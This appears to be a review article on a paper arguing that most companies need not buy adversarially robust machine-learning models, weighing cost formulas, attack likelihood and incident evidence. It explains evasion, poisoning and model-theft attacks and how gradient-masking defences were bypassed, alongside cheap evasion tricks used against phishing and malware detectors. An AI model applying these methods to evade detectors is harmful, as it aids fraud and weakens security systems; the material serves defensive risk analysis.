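# "You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks" by Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris

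## What the paper claims and the view it opposes

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine learning model err, leak information or learn the wrong thing. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, carefully chosen changes to an input can reverse the decision of an otherwise accurate model. The usual advice to worried companies is to build a robust model, one that an attacker cannot easily force into error. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), by Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris, argues against taking that advice by default. Raff, Benaroch and Farris say most companies should first work out how likely an attack is and what it would cost them, then look for ways to reduce the risk by changing the system around the model.

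Raff and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in June 2023 and published a revised version in October 2025 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Raff and Farris worked at Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm and government contractor, at the time of writing, and Raff has since moved to the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. He researches cybersecurity, malware detection and adversarial machine learning, according to *Professor Edward Raff*, his profile page at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.

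Benaroch comes from a different field, the economics of information technology, and especially the use of financial techniques to value technology investments and measure their risk (Syracuse University, *Michel Benaroch*). The publications listed on that page include a 2018 article on cybersecurity investment decisions. In *Managing Information Technology Investment Risk*, Benaroch (2002) advised managers to build "real options" into a project, meaning rights to delay, expand or abandon it later, to balance risk against reward. This background probably did a lot to shape the paper's treatment of robustness as an investment with a price and an expected return. The paper calculates expected costs and doesn't use option pricing, but its advice to postpone robustness while keeping it in the plans looks much like an option to wait.

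### Attacks on a fraud-detection model

Take an online shop that uses a model to screen card payments. The model receives a list of numbers about each order, such as the amount, the hour and the distance between the billing and delivery addresses, and labels the order fraudulent or genuine. Call the list $x$, the model $f$ and the correct label $y$. An adversarial example is an altered input $A(x)$ that meets two conditions:

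$$\|A(x)-x\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(A(x)) \ne y$$

The first condition keeps the change small, and $p$ determines how the change is measured. With $p=\infty$, no number on the list may change by more than $\epsilon$. With $p=2$, $\epsilon$ limits the straight-line distance between the old list and the new one. The second condition is that the model gets the altered input wrong. For example, a thief with a stolen card might buy slightly less and order a few hours later in the day, so that the model approves an order it would otherwise have stopped.

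The formula comes mainly from research on images, where a small enough $\epsilon$ means a person sees no difference. It fits fraud only loosely, because the thief cares only whether the goods arrive, not whether the order looks the same as before.

The thief has carried out an evasion attack, altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. A poisoning attack alters the training data. A fraud ring might get some of its own orders into the shop's records under the label "genuine", so that the next version of the model learns to approve similar orders. It might also plant a backdoor, an odd combination of details that the model always approves. The third type in the paper is the inversion attack, in which the attacker extracts either customer records from the training data or a working copy of the model itself, which is also called model theft.

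How dangerous any of these is depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Raff and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its defences, and holds a copy of the training data. For the shop, this might be someone who has already broken into its servers.
- A grey-box attacker knows some of this, as a former contractor would who remembers what kind of model the shop uses and which details it takes into account.
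- A black-box attacker can only submit orders and see which ones pass.

An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the target model can still use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, working out an attack on the substitute, and then using that attack against the target.

### Why robust models tend to lose accuracy

The standard way to make a model robust is adversarial training. In ordinary training, engineers choose the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss $\ell$, a measure of error, over the training data. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that calculation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write it as

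$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N} \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta)\right]$$

where $F_\theta$ is the model and $N$ is the number of values in the input. For each order in its records, the shop would search for the small change $\delta$ that makes the model most wrong, adjust the model so that it gets the altered order right, and repeat. The search usually runs by projected gradient descent: compute which way to nudge each number to raise the loss, take a small step, pull back anything that has strayed past $\epsilon$, and go again. Training on examples made this way became the leading defence against attacks that follow the gradient, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026). It is expensive because every step of training now contains an attack.

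The loss of accuracy has a different cause. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that models learn many features that help them predict but that a small change to the input can destroy. A feature is useful if it agrees with the correct label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change. Suppose that fraudulent orders at the shop are often for round sums. An ordinary model uses this pattern to catch more fraud, but a thief can evade it by adding a pack of chewing gum to the order. A robust model has to give the pattern little weight, so it misses the many fraudsters who don't disguise their totals.

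Later work shows that this explains only part of the problem. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, including Raff, trained several copies of an image classifier from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on one also fooled the others. They took an attack that did to be exploiting a real feature of the data, and counted the rest as bugs, meaning blind spots in one particular model. When they randomly flipped, cropped and rotated the altered images, ordinary adversarial images kept their false label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of those built not to fool the other models went back to the correct one. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the permitted change was small, and adversarial training protected well against them. A blind spot carries no information about the right answer, so closing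 it should not in itself make a model less accurate. This suggests that some robustness may be possible with less loss of accuracy than the paper's general trade-off implies, though adversarial training as now practised does usually reduce accuracy.

### The thesis and its limits

Raff and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between security and robustness. They use "security" to mean a company's whole process for maintaining, validating and deploying a model. "Robustness" covers only the mechanisms that mitigate adversarial attacks, which have drawbacks of their own. At the shop, security includes controlling who may edit the order records and routinely checking a sample of approved orders, while robustness concerns whether the model itself resists a doctored order.

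Raff, Benaroch and Farris conclude that robustness is usually the wrong thing for the average company to spend money on first, and that tackling it immediately is "likely counterproductive". How much a company needs it depends on how likely an attack is, how often attacks come and what the lost accuracy costs. They support this with a break-even formula, a table that rates nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge, and a set of design mitigations, which are changes around the model that make attacks rarer or less harmful.

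They also cite a survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. This is weaker support than it may seem, because it shows that most companies would find robustness hard to achieve but not whether they need it.

Other writers have independently reached parts of the same position. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a philosophical paper, argues that trust in a model should depend on how it copes with the conditions it is likely to meet, so keeping adversaries away from the system can substitute for adversarial robustness. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) argues more bluntly that adversarial examples hardly ever arise by accident, so there is nothing to defend against where there is no adversary. Both arguments are sound for a model that only trusted people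 can reach. They help the shop much less, because it has to take orders from strangers, some of whom are thieves.

Raff and colleagues still see a use for robustness. They accept that an adversary with enough time and resources will succeed, and that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in if companies improve only their ordinary security. They therefore want robustness on every company's long-term roadmap "at a minimum". Some organisations, including banks, need it now, so a bank would get different advice from the shop even if both ran the same fraud model.

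In a conversation excerpted in The MLSecOps Podcast's *Season 2 Finale*, Raff also conceded that a white-box attack on a large language model could be worth the trouble. He said these models are so expensive to train that many companies will use the same few, so an attack on one would reach everyone who relies on it.

The authors also defend research on attacks and defences, regardless of its practical use. Innocuous changes can badly disrupt a model, which in their view raises a basic scientific question about what these methods learn and why.

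### The case for testing against the worst case

Researchers on the other side judge a defence by how well it withstands the strongest attack an informed attacker can make. A defence that works because attackers do not know about it stops working when they find out, and the defender may be slow to notice. These researchers therefore think a defence should be tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows about it and changes the attack to get round it.

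The best-known demonstration is by Athalye and colleagues. They took nine defences presented as robust against white-box attackers in papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, and attacked each one under the conditions its inventors had set. They circumvented six completely and one in part.

The seven defences were weak because they all relied on hiding or scrambling the gradient, which shows how each change to the input affects the model's error. Attackers normally follow the gradient, so standard attacks stalled and the models looked safe. If the shop rounds every amount to the nearest ten dollars before passing it to the model, for example, tiny changes have no effect and the thief has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues got past defences of this kind by running the model as usual but computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there. This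 gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

To attack defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The inventors of one such defence, which resized and padded images at random, had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible. The inventors' strongest attack had left the classifier 32.8% accurate, but the new one reduced its accuracy to zero.

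Adversarial training was one of the two defences that held up, but only partly. On a standard set of small images, the model trained this way was 47% accurate under attack, while an ordinary classifier is about 95% accurate on unaltered images.

Athalye and colleagues concluded from this that a convincing threat model should grant the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to query it. This is roughly what Raff and colleagues call a grey-box attacker, and they rate grey-box evasion as one of the few realistic cases, so the two sides are closer here than their language suggests.

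More recently, Cullen (2025) argues that defences are rarely more than the best response to particular attacks, and that attackers can often defeat them once they are in use. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, ranks the belief that a fixed set of attacks can establish safety as the riskiest assumption in the field, because new attacks routinely defeat models that had withstood a seemingly sufficient set. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) comes closest to a rebuttal of Raff and colleagues, although it does not appear to be a response to them. It defends robust models against the objection that models are usually parts of larger systems, which is roughly where their argument begins.

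This record is a problem for both sides. A company that leaves its model unprotected because outsiders don't know how it works is relying on ignorance that an adaptive attacker can overcome. But a company that pays for a robust model may find that next year's attack defeats it, which supports the caution Raff and colleagues recommend. A worst-case test also measures only how much damage a determined attacker could do, not how many such attackers the company will meet, and much of the paper's case depends on that number.

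### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The preprint's abstract describes a survey of attacks and their occurrence in the real world. For the 2025 version, Raff and colleagues reframed the paper as an argument that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for robust models. They no longer claim to be the first to discuss the risk from both an organisational and a design perspective, and they now credit Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues with earlier work on the gap between attack research and practice.

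The most important addition is a caveat that the table's ratings are for the average company, and that an attack marked as impractical may be a realistic worry for a particular organisation. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful to any one reader, who still has to find out whether the ratings apply to their own company.

The authors also added a call for benchmarks with realistic threat models, arguing that researchers have no ready way to study attacks on an entire system. Raff and Benaroch had already done some work of this kind. For *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025), they and their colleagues asked accountants and a lawyer how firms falsify their accounts in practice, then simulated firms trying to raise their reported earnings while lowering their M-score, a widely used fraud indicator with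 a public formula. With changes of up to 20% to individual entries, the attack achieved both aims in 66% of the annual reports they tested, compared with at most 13% for standard methods.

The evidence is older than the publication date suggests. The cost model, the ratings and the eight case studies are essentially the same as in 2023. The newest incidents among the case studies date from about 2021, and none involves a chat assistant or an AI agent. The text still describes OpenAI's licensing of GPT-3 to Microsoft, a 2020 deal, as recent.

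Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to either version. The relevant criticisms come from research that tests the paper's premises and from checking its reasoning.

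## Whether a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues rest their advice against robust models on a short cost calculation. It starts from risk exposure, the probability of an attack multiplied by what the attack costs the victim, and uses five quantities:

- $A$, the accuracy of the ordinary model
- $p$, the share of all inputs that are attacks
- $z$, the accuracy a company gives up by making the model robust
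- $c_n$, the cost of an ordinary error
- $c_a$, the cost of an error caused by an attacker

Take the online shop again. Its ordinary model gets a share $1-A$ of normal orders wrong, and Raff and colleagues assume that it gets every attack wrong. The expected cost per order is therefore

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p$$

The robust model has a higher error rate, $1-A+z$, but the same rate applies to attacks:

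$$c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

The two models cost the same when these expressions are equal, which simplifies to

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the saving from the attacks the robust model stops, and the right side is the cost of its extra mistakes on normal orders. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to $z = Ap$. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at most 0.95 percentage points lower, or at least 94.05%.

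Equal costs are a convenient assumption, and the authors admit that it is unrealistic. Their example is a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may pay the money back, or a court may force repayment, while a criminal may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. They say the costs could differ by orders of magnitude and that this could make a robust model worthwhile, but they don't work out by how much. Writing $r$ for the ratio $c_a/c_n$ and solving for $z$ gives

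$$z = \frac{p\,r\,A}{1-p+p\,r}$$

With the same 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the shop can give up 0.95 points of accuracy at $r=1$, 8.7 points at $r=10$ and 47.7 points at $r=100$. Nobody would screen payments with a model that is wrong more than half the time, so the last figure mostly shows how much the attacks cost the shop. At $r=100$, the 1% of orders that are attacks cost it more than getting every other order wrong would, so it would probably do better not to rely on either model alone.

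The change from $r=1$ to $r=10$ matters more in practice. With the same attackers and the same ordinary model, a robust model that is six points less accurate is worth using at $r=10$ but not at $r=1$. The formula therefore can't support a general recommendation against robustness without numerical values for $p$ and $r$, and Raff and colleagues give only labels such as "low", "medium" and "large". A company can at least find an upper limit for its own $p$ by auditing a random sample of its model's decisions.

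### Adding the cost of training

Training a robust model also costs more. Raff and colleagues call the premium $D_R$ and find that, with equal error costs $c$, the break-even point is $c = D_R/(Ap-z)$. This compares a one-off payment with the cost of errors on a single prediction. To make the units match, the premium has to be spread over the number of predictions $N$ that the model makes before the company next retrains it:

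$$c = \frac{D_R}{N(Ap - z)}$$

The denominator is the net number of errors the robust model avoids. Suppose the premium is \$1 million, the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, and $A$ and $p$ are as before. Over 100 million predictions, it avoids 450,000 errors, so it pays for itself if each error costs more than about \$2.22. Over 100,000 predictions, it avoids only 450, so each error would have to cost more than about \$2,222.

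This supports the paper's advice to smaller companies. A payment network can spread the premium over billions of transactions, but a regional shop that retrains its model every quarter has to pay it again before recovering much of the first payment. If $z$ is larger than $Ap$, the robust model causes more errors than it prevents, so when both kinds of error cost the same, the company can't recover the premium at any volume of predictions.

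### Mistakes in the paper's equations

Two equations have the same errors in the 2023 and 2025 versions. The simplified break-even equation is missing a $z$ after $c_n$. As printed, with equal costs, it reduces to $Ap=1$, which would require a perfect model and nothing but attacks. The equation with the training premium subtracts the cost of attacks on the robust model instead of adding it, so successful attacks would save the company money. Both look like typos, because the results that follow are right.

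The equation for a robust model also doesn't match the text. Raff and colleagues say they assume that every attack on such a model fails, but in their equation, attacks succeed at the model's ordinary error rate. The difference is small in their example, where the stated assumption would raise the largest acceptable loss from 0.95 to 1.01 points.

The argument also contains a more serious mistake. Raff, Benaroch and Farris say that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the ordinary model is least accurate, and infer that it won't be effective because robustness will lower accuracy further. Their own formula gives the opposite result. With equal costs, the saving per prediction is $c(Ap-z)$, which rises with the ordinary model's accuracy, $A$. If 1% of inputs are attacks ($p$) and robustness lowers accuracy by half a point ($z$), the saving is four and a half times as large with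 a 95% accurate ordinary model as with a 60% accurate one. The companies with the most accurate models have the most to gain, so this reason for the general recommendation fails.

### When the robust model stops only some attacks

Two years before the preprint, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, had analysed the same trade-off. Their rule is to leave the model undefended if the share of attacks is no larger than

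$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}} + \Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the accuracy lost on normal inputs and $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ is the accuracy gained on attacked ones. Like the simplest version of the later formula, this treats both kinds of error as equally expensive.

Samsinger and colleagues applied it to results from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that established the standard form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten categories, adversarial training had lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. From these results, they calculated a break-even point of about 17% attacks. With another group's results on the same images, it was about 10%.

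For the same loss of accuracy, the formula from Raff and colleagues gives a break-even point of only 8.3%, because they treat the robust model as 87.3% accurate on attacked images too. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% under their strongest attack. If we use that figure and still assume that the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the break-even point rises to about 15%. Raff and colleagues therefore overestimated robust models, and correcting this strengthens their case.

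### Attackers who respond to the defence

In both calculations so far, $p$ stays the same whichever model the company uses. Real attackers choose whether to attack, and Samsinger and colleagues included that choice. Suppose a thief spends \$5 preparing each doctored order, gains \$200 if it goes through and loses a \$10 stolen card number if it doesn't. Attacking pays as long as more than about 7% of attempts succeed:

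$$\frac{5+10}{200+10} \approx 0.07$$

A robust model that stops three attacks in four reduces the thief's expected profit from \$195 to \$37.50 per attempt, so attacking is still profitable. Samsinger and colleagues argue that attackers' costs and penalties are usually small compared with the reward, so a rational attacker will attack as often as possible. The decision to defend then depends on the largest share of inputs that attackers could control rather than the share they attack today. Samsinger and colleagues add that this share may realistically be as low as 1%, in which case a company might rationally leave its model undefended even though attackers never stop.

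That prediction seems too strong, since documented attacks are much rarer than it implies. But it shows a problem with using a fixed $p$. A shop that measures few attacks today may have a weakness that no thief has found yet, and once one succeeds, others are likely to follow. The effect of installing a robust model is harder to predict. Some thieves will move to an easier target, which makes robustness more valuable than the formula implies. Others will try again. If each attempt independently had a one in four chance of success, a thief who tried four times would succeed at least once about 68% of the time.

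Attackers also choose which inputs to attack. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) study attacks on the kind of data a fraud model uses. Their attacker alters a transaction only when the gain exceeds the cost by some margin. A \$2,000 fraud can justify buying a different phone to place the order, while a \$200 fraud may not. So attacks will tend to concentrate on the orders where an error is most expensive, and a shop that estimates $c_a$ from its average order will set $r$ too low.

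Kireev and colleagues found that defences which treat every input as equally important can make a model less robust against attackers who value some inputs more than others. They trained models against attackers limited by a financial budget instead of by how much they could change an input. For this, the defender needs only a likely lower bound on the attacker's costs, not the exact figures.

### What robustness costs now

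Raff and colleagues say an ordinary model costs between \$40 and \$100,000 to train, and that a robust one can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. They attribute this multiple to Mądry and colleagues, whose experiments imply a much smaller one. Mądry and colleagues ran a seven-step attack on each CIFAR-10 training image. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so robust training takes roughly eight times as much in total. For handwritten digits they used 40 steps, which makes it about 41 times.

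The robust model could cost more than this if it also needs a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that it does, and used one ten times wider than their starting point, which requires roughly a hundred times the arithmetic per image. But their ordinary model reached 95.2% on that same wide network, so in a fair comparison the robust model still costs about eight times as much. If the ordinary model costs \$100,000, the robust one would cost around \$700,000 more, instead of the \$10 million or more that the paper's range implies.

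Methods for training robust models with less computation already existed when the preprint appeared. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes two. One, from 2019, uses each gradient both to strengthen the attack and to update the model, which removes most of the extra computation. The other, from 2020, uses a one-step attack, which should roughly double the computation needed for training. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust models with a standard set of strong attacks, these methods keep 41.5% and 43.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.0% for the original model by Mądry and colleagues.

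However, within a few passes through the data, one-step training can produce a model that resists the exact attack it was trained on while its accuracy against stronger attacks falls to almost zero. A company that tests only with the training attack would miss this failure, because its results would improve. To catch it early, Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used to build each attack with the gradient after the attack, and shorten the attack's steps when the two stop pointing in similar directions. This prevented the failure in their experiments, and the check adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients.

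A company can now match the robustness of 2017 at a small extra cost, but the robustness reached by 2025 is still expensive. The model at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026 used 300 million synthetic images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly better results, with 95.8% ordinary accuracy and 75.0% under attack, but its model was trained for 10,000 epochs, five times as many as the earlier record holder.

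The loss of accuracy is harder to reduce. RobustBench understates it because the ordinary model it lists, at 94.8%, is a much smaller network than the leading robust model, which scores only about one point lower. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with the best ordinary models available. The ten most robust trailed by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 21.2 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and 13.1 points on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand categories. Some of this gap comes from differences in network design. Against ordinary models with the same or a similar design, the average loss across all the robust models was 7.6, 17.5 and 8.5 points, respectively.

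The gap to the best ordinary model is probably the right one for a company free to choose any model. If the robust model's accuracy under attack is $q$ and the ordinary model fails under every attack, the break-even share of attacks is $p = z/(z+rq)$. The table applies this formula to recent robust models. The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested the ImageNet model on 1,000 images, with permitted changes half as large as those for CIFAR.

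| Images | Best ordinary model | Robust model, normal images | Robust model, under attack | Break-even at $r=1$ | At $r=10$ | At $r=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.3% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.2% | 42.7% | 33% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 79.1% | 53.1% | 18% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, a company that expects 1% of its inputs to be attacks should reject all three robust models, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If an attack costs ten times as much, the CIFAR-10 model becomes worth using, and at a hundred times, all three are. These figures leave out the extra cost of training a robust model. They also apply only to images, so the company would have to measure the loss in accuracy on its own data.

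Better training methods can also change whether a robust model is worth using for a particular task. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) deals with models that work out where a photograph was taken. On one such model, the new method lost 4.6 points of ordinary accuracy and scored 47.3% under attack, while standard adversarial training had to lose 14.3 points to beat that score. If an error costs the same with or without an attack, the new method lowers the break-even share of attacks from about 23% to 9%.

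### Losses that fall on other people

The formula includes only the company's own costs. When a fraudulent order gets through, some of the loss may fall on the cardholder or the bank that issued the card, and the shop has no financial reason to count it. Suppose an ordinary error costs the shop \$50, and a successful attack costs it \$200 and other people another \$300. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, a robust model saves the shop money if it lowers accuracy by less than 3.7 points. If everyone's losses are counted, $r$ rises from 4 to 10 and the threshold rises to 8.7 points. A robust model that lowers accuracy by six points would therefore increase the shop's losses but reduce the total.

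Ordinary errors also harm other people, though. If each one costs a genuine customer \$50 in wasted time and missed purchases, $r$ falls to 5 and the affordable loss to 4.6 points, so the model that loses six points is again not worth buying. Similarly, a robust medical model might prevent a rare manipulated diagnosis but make ordinary mistakes more often. Harm to third parties is a reason to redo the calculation with their losses included, but it doesn't automatically favour robustness.

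For some systems, the law limits how far a company can rely on its own cost calculation. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. These measures may prevent, detect or respond to attacks, so the article doesn't specifically require adversarial training. The Act counts models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The lender in the paper's example would therefore have to address these attacks even if it calculated that doing so wasn't worth the cost, while the shop could still decide on cost alone.

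## How likely each kind of attack is

The break-even formula needs a value for $p$, the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues have no measurements of it. Instead they rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge, and say they inferred the entries from each scenario and "our judgment". In compact form, with their estimate of $p$ after each label, the ratings are:

| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
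|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (near zero) | Unrealistic (near zero) | Impractical (near zero) |
| Inversion, including model theft | Solvable (low) | Solvable (low) | Impractical (near zero) |
| Evasion | Realistic (low) | Realistic (medium) | Impractical (near zero) |

A realistic attack has a reasonable chance of success and a measurable effect. An unrealistic attack isn't practical in most cases and is unlikely unless the company is negligent. An impractical attack requires so much information that it would cost the attacker too much. A solvable attack could happen, but existing tools deal with it well without a robust model. The "solvable" label doesn't indicate how likely an attack is, since black-box inversion and black-box evasion have the same low probability.

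The ratings concern how likely each attack is against an average firm. Laboratory research mostly shows which attacks are possible, and incident reports show which have happened, but neither is enough to show that an attack is likely for an average firm. Much of the disagreement over the ratings comes from treating one kind of evidence as if it were another.

### Why a white-box attacker may have an easier route

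All three white-box ratings depend on the same argument. To learn everything about a model, an attacker normally has to break into the company's systems, and someone who is already inside can usually get what they want without attacking the model. For example, researchers have shown that small changes to a medical scan can switch a model's diagnosis between benign and cancerous. Editing the patient's record would have the same result and take much less work than altering the scan undetected.

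The other example is malware. Malware writers can "pack" a program, obscuring its contents so that a scanner can't read them. Packing tools are cheap and easy to get, so Raff and colleagues see little reason for malware writers to use machine learning to evade detection.

The medical example is convincing as long as the attacker has to break in first. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work on AI in companies what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% said that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires. This supports the rating for the average firm.

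Some attackers don't need to break in, though. Anti-virus software runs on the customer's computer, where anyone can take it apart. One of the paper's case studies is a white-box evasion of this kind, for which Raff and colleagues call robust methods one of the only viable remedies. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents said they adapted models from third parties. If the original model is public, an attacker can start with a model similar to the target.

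The packing example suggests instead that a company will set $p$ too low if it counts only sophisticated attacks. Packing is itself a way to make a model err, so the malware author has still carried out an evasion attack, though a crude one. Even so, buying a robust model may not help the company much, because adversarial training usually teaches a model to resist small changes, and packing changes most of the file.

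### Evasion with imperfect knowledge

Raff and colleagues say that grey-box attacks succeed at most 33% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. They cite *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which Raff co-authored.

Earlier research on transfer attacks had usually let the attacker train the substitute model on the same data as the victim model. Richards and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely their labelled data. They gave the attacker and victim sets of images that overlapped by 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and also varied how many categories the two models had in common. The attacker knew what kind of network the victim used, but could not query it and had only one attempt. For each combination, the researchers trained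 both models from scratch, attacked the substitute with up to 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent and tested the altered images on the victim. They ran most combinations five times.

The attacks became less predictable as well as less successful. On two of the larger datasets, having more data in common with the victim greatly helped the attacker, with correlations of about 0.8. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.43, and attackers who shared none of the data did better than those who shared all of it. On CIFAR-100, attacks were more successful on average when the models had fewer categories in common, but the results also varied more from run to run. An attacker with only one chance would find it hard to plan around this unpredictability.

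The 33% figure can understate the damage, because Richards and colleagues measured success as the drop in the victim's accuracy. That drop can't be larger than the model's original accuracy. If a model falls from 60% accuracy to 27%, success is 33%, even though the model has lost more than half of its correct answers. They also report 35% for one combination on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 categories, so 33% is not an upper limit.

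They also removed much of the uncertainty by modifying the attack. The new version repeatedly leaves out a random selection of the substitute model's categories and averages the results, so it doesn't depend on any category the victim model may lack. Success then varied much less with the number of shared categories, and an attacker could estimate a minimum success rate in advance.

Richards and colleagues ruled out queries, which is the biggest limitation of their work for the online shop. A thief can place an order, see whether it goes through and try again. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recent attacks can evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Raff and colleagues reason that black-box attacks must do worse than grey-box ones because the attacker has even less information, but this doesn't follow when the attacker can get more information by querying the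 classifier.

The number of models open to black-box evasion is unclear. About 35% of respondents to a survey by Grosse and colleagues met the basic conditions for it. About 16% allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most published attacks need. Many firms therefore either block these attacks or do nothing to slow them down.

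When attacker and victim both used adversarial training but had few categories in common, the training lowered the victim's accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 percentage points, a result that strengthens the case against robust models. Richards and colleagues suggest that the victim had learned to resist attacks built on its own data and categories, but then faced attacks built on different ones.

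### What attackers do in practice

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages (NIST gives the number as 4,600). Most were unlike anything in the training data, but 100 appeared to be deliberate evasions. In those, the attackers had used simple, decades-old methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

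This is good evidence that crude evasion happens, but weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion doesn't, because of how the pages reached the researchers. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a commercial detector that compares each page with the websites of known brands and gives it a confidence score for imitating one. The detector blocks pages with high scores and lets through pages with low scores, so analysts see only those in between. If the detector in the 2022 study worked in the same way, a well-optimised attack would have received a low score and never reached the analysts. On their conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues say that real attackers may compute gradients after all, but that nobody can yet prove it, and they call for forensic methods to find out.

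Attackers also have less need for gradients than the research literature suggests. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, commented on the same poster that the expensive part for criminals is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, not the optimisation. That cost has probably fallen since, now that AI agents can write much of the software.

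An attacker can search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes one who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers simple blind changes the most practical attack on network intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally can't query.

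Crude attacks can still do a lot of damage. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes and other people's photos to try to claim unemployment benefits. Prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system, as part of a \$2.5 million fraud.

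NIST contrasts these cases with several from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the non-profit MITRE. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported evasion attacks on two detectors, one for malware traffic and one for the domain names that botnets generate. Researchers also evaded an anti-virus model and an email filter. None of these demonstrations led to real-world attacks, so counting every ATLAS entry as a real attack overestimates the risk.

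Raff and colleagues took most of their case studies from ATLAS, leaving out attacks that people carried out entirely by hand, such as the 2016 attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Leaving these out makes sense when deciding whether adversarial training is worthwhile. But it removes the kind of attack that criminals seem to prefer, so the short list that remains can't show that attacks on models are rare.

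An attacker who gets past the model may still fail to deceive the victim. In two studies with 470 participants, Yuan, Hao and colleagues found that people spotted real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages (*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, 2024). Blurring a logo may fool the detector but also alert the victim. Still, the most effective pages that Draganovic and colleagues tested deceived almost all of their 126 participants.

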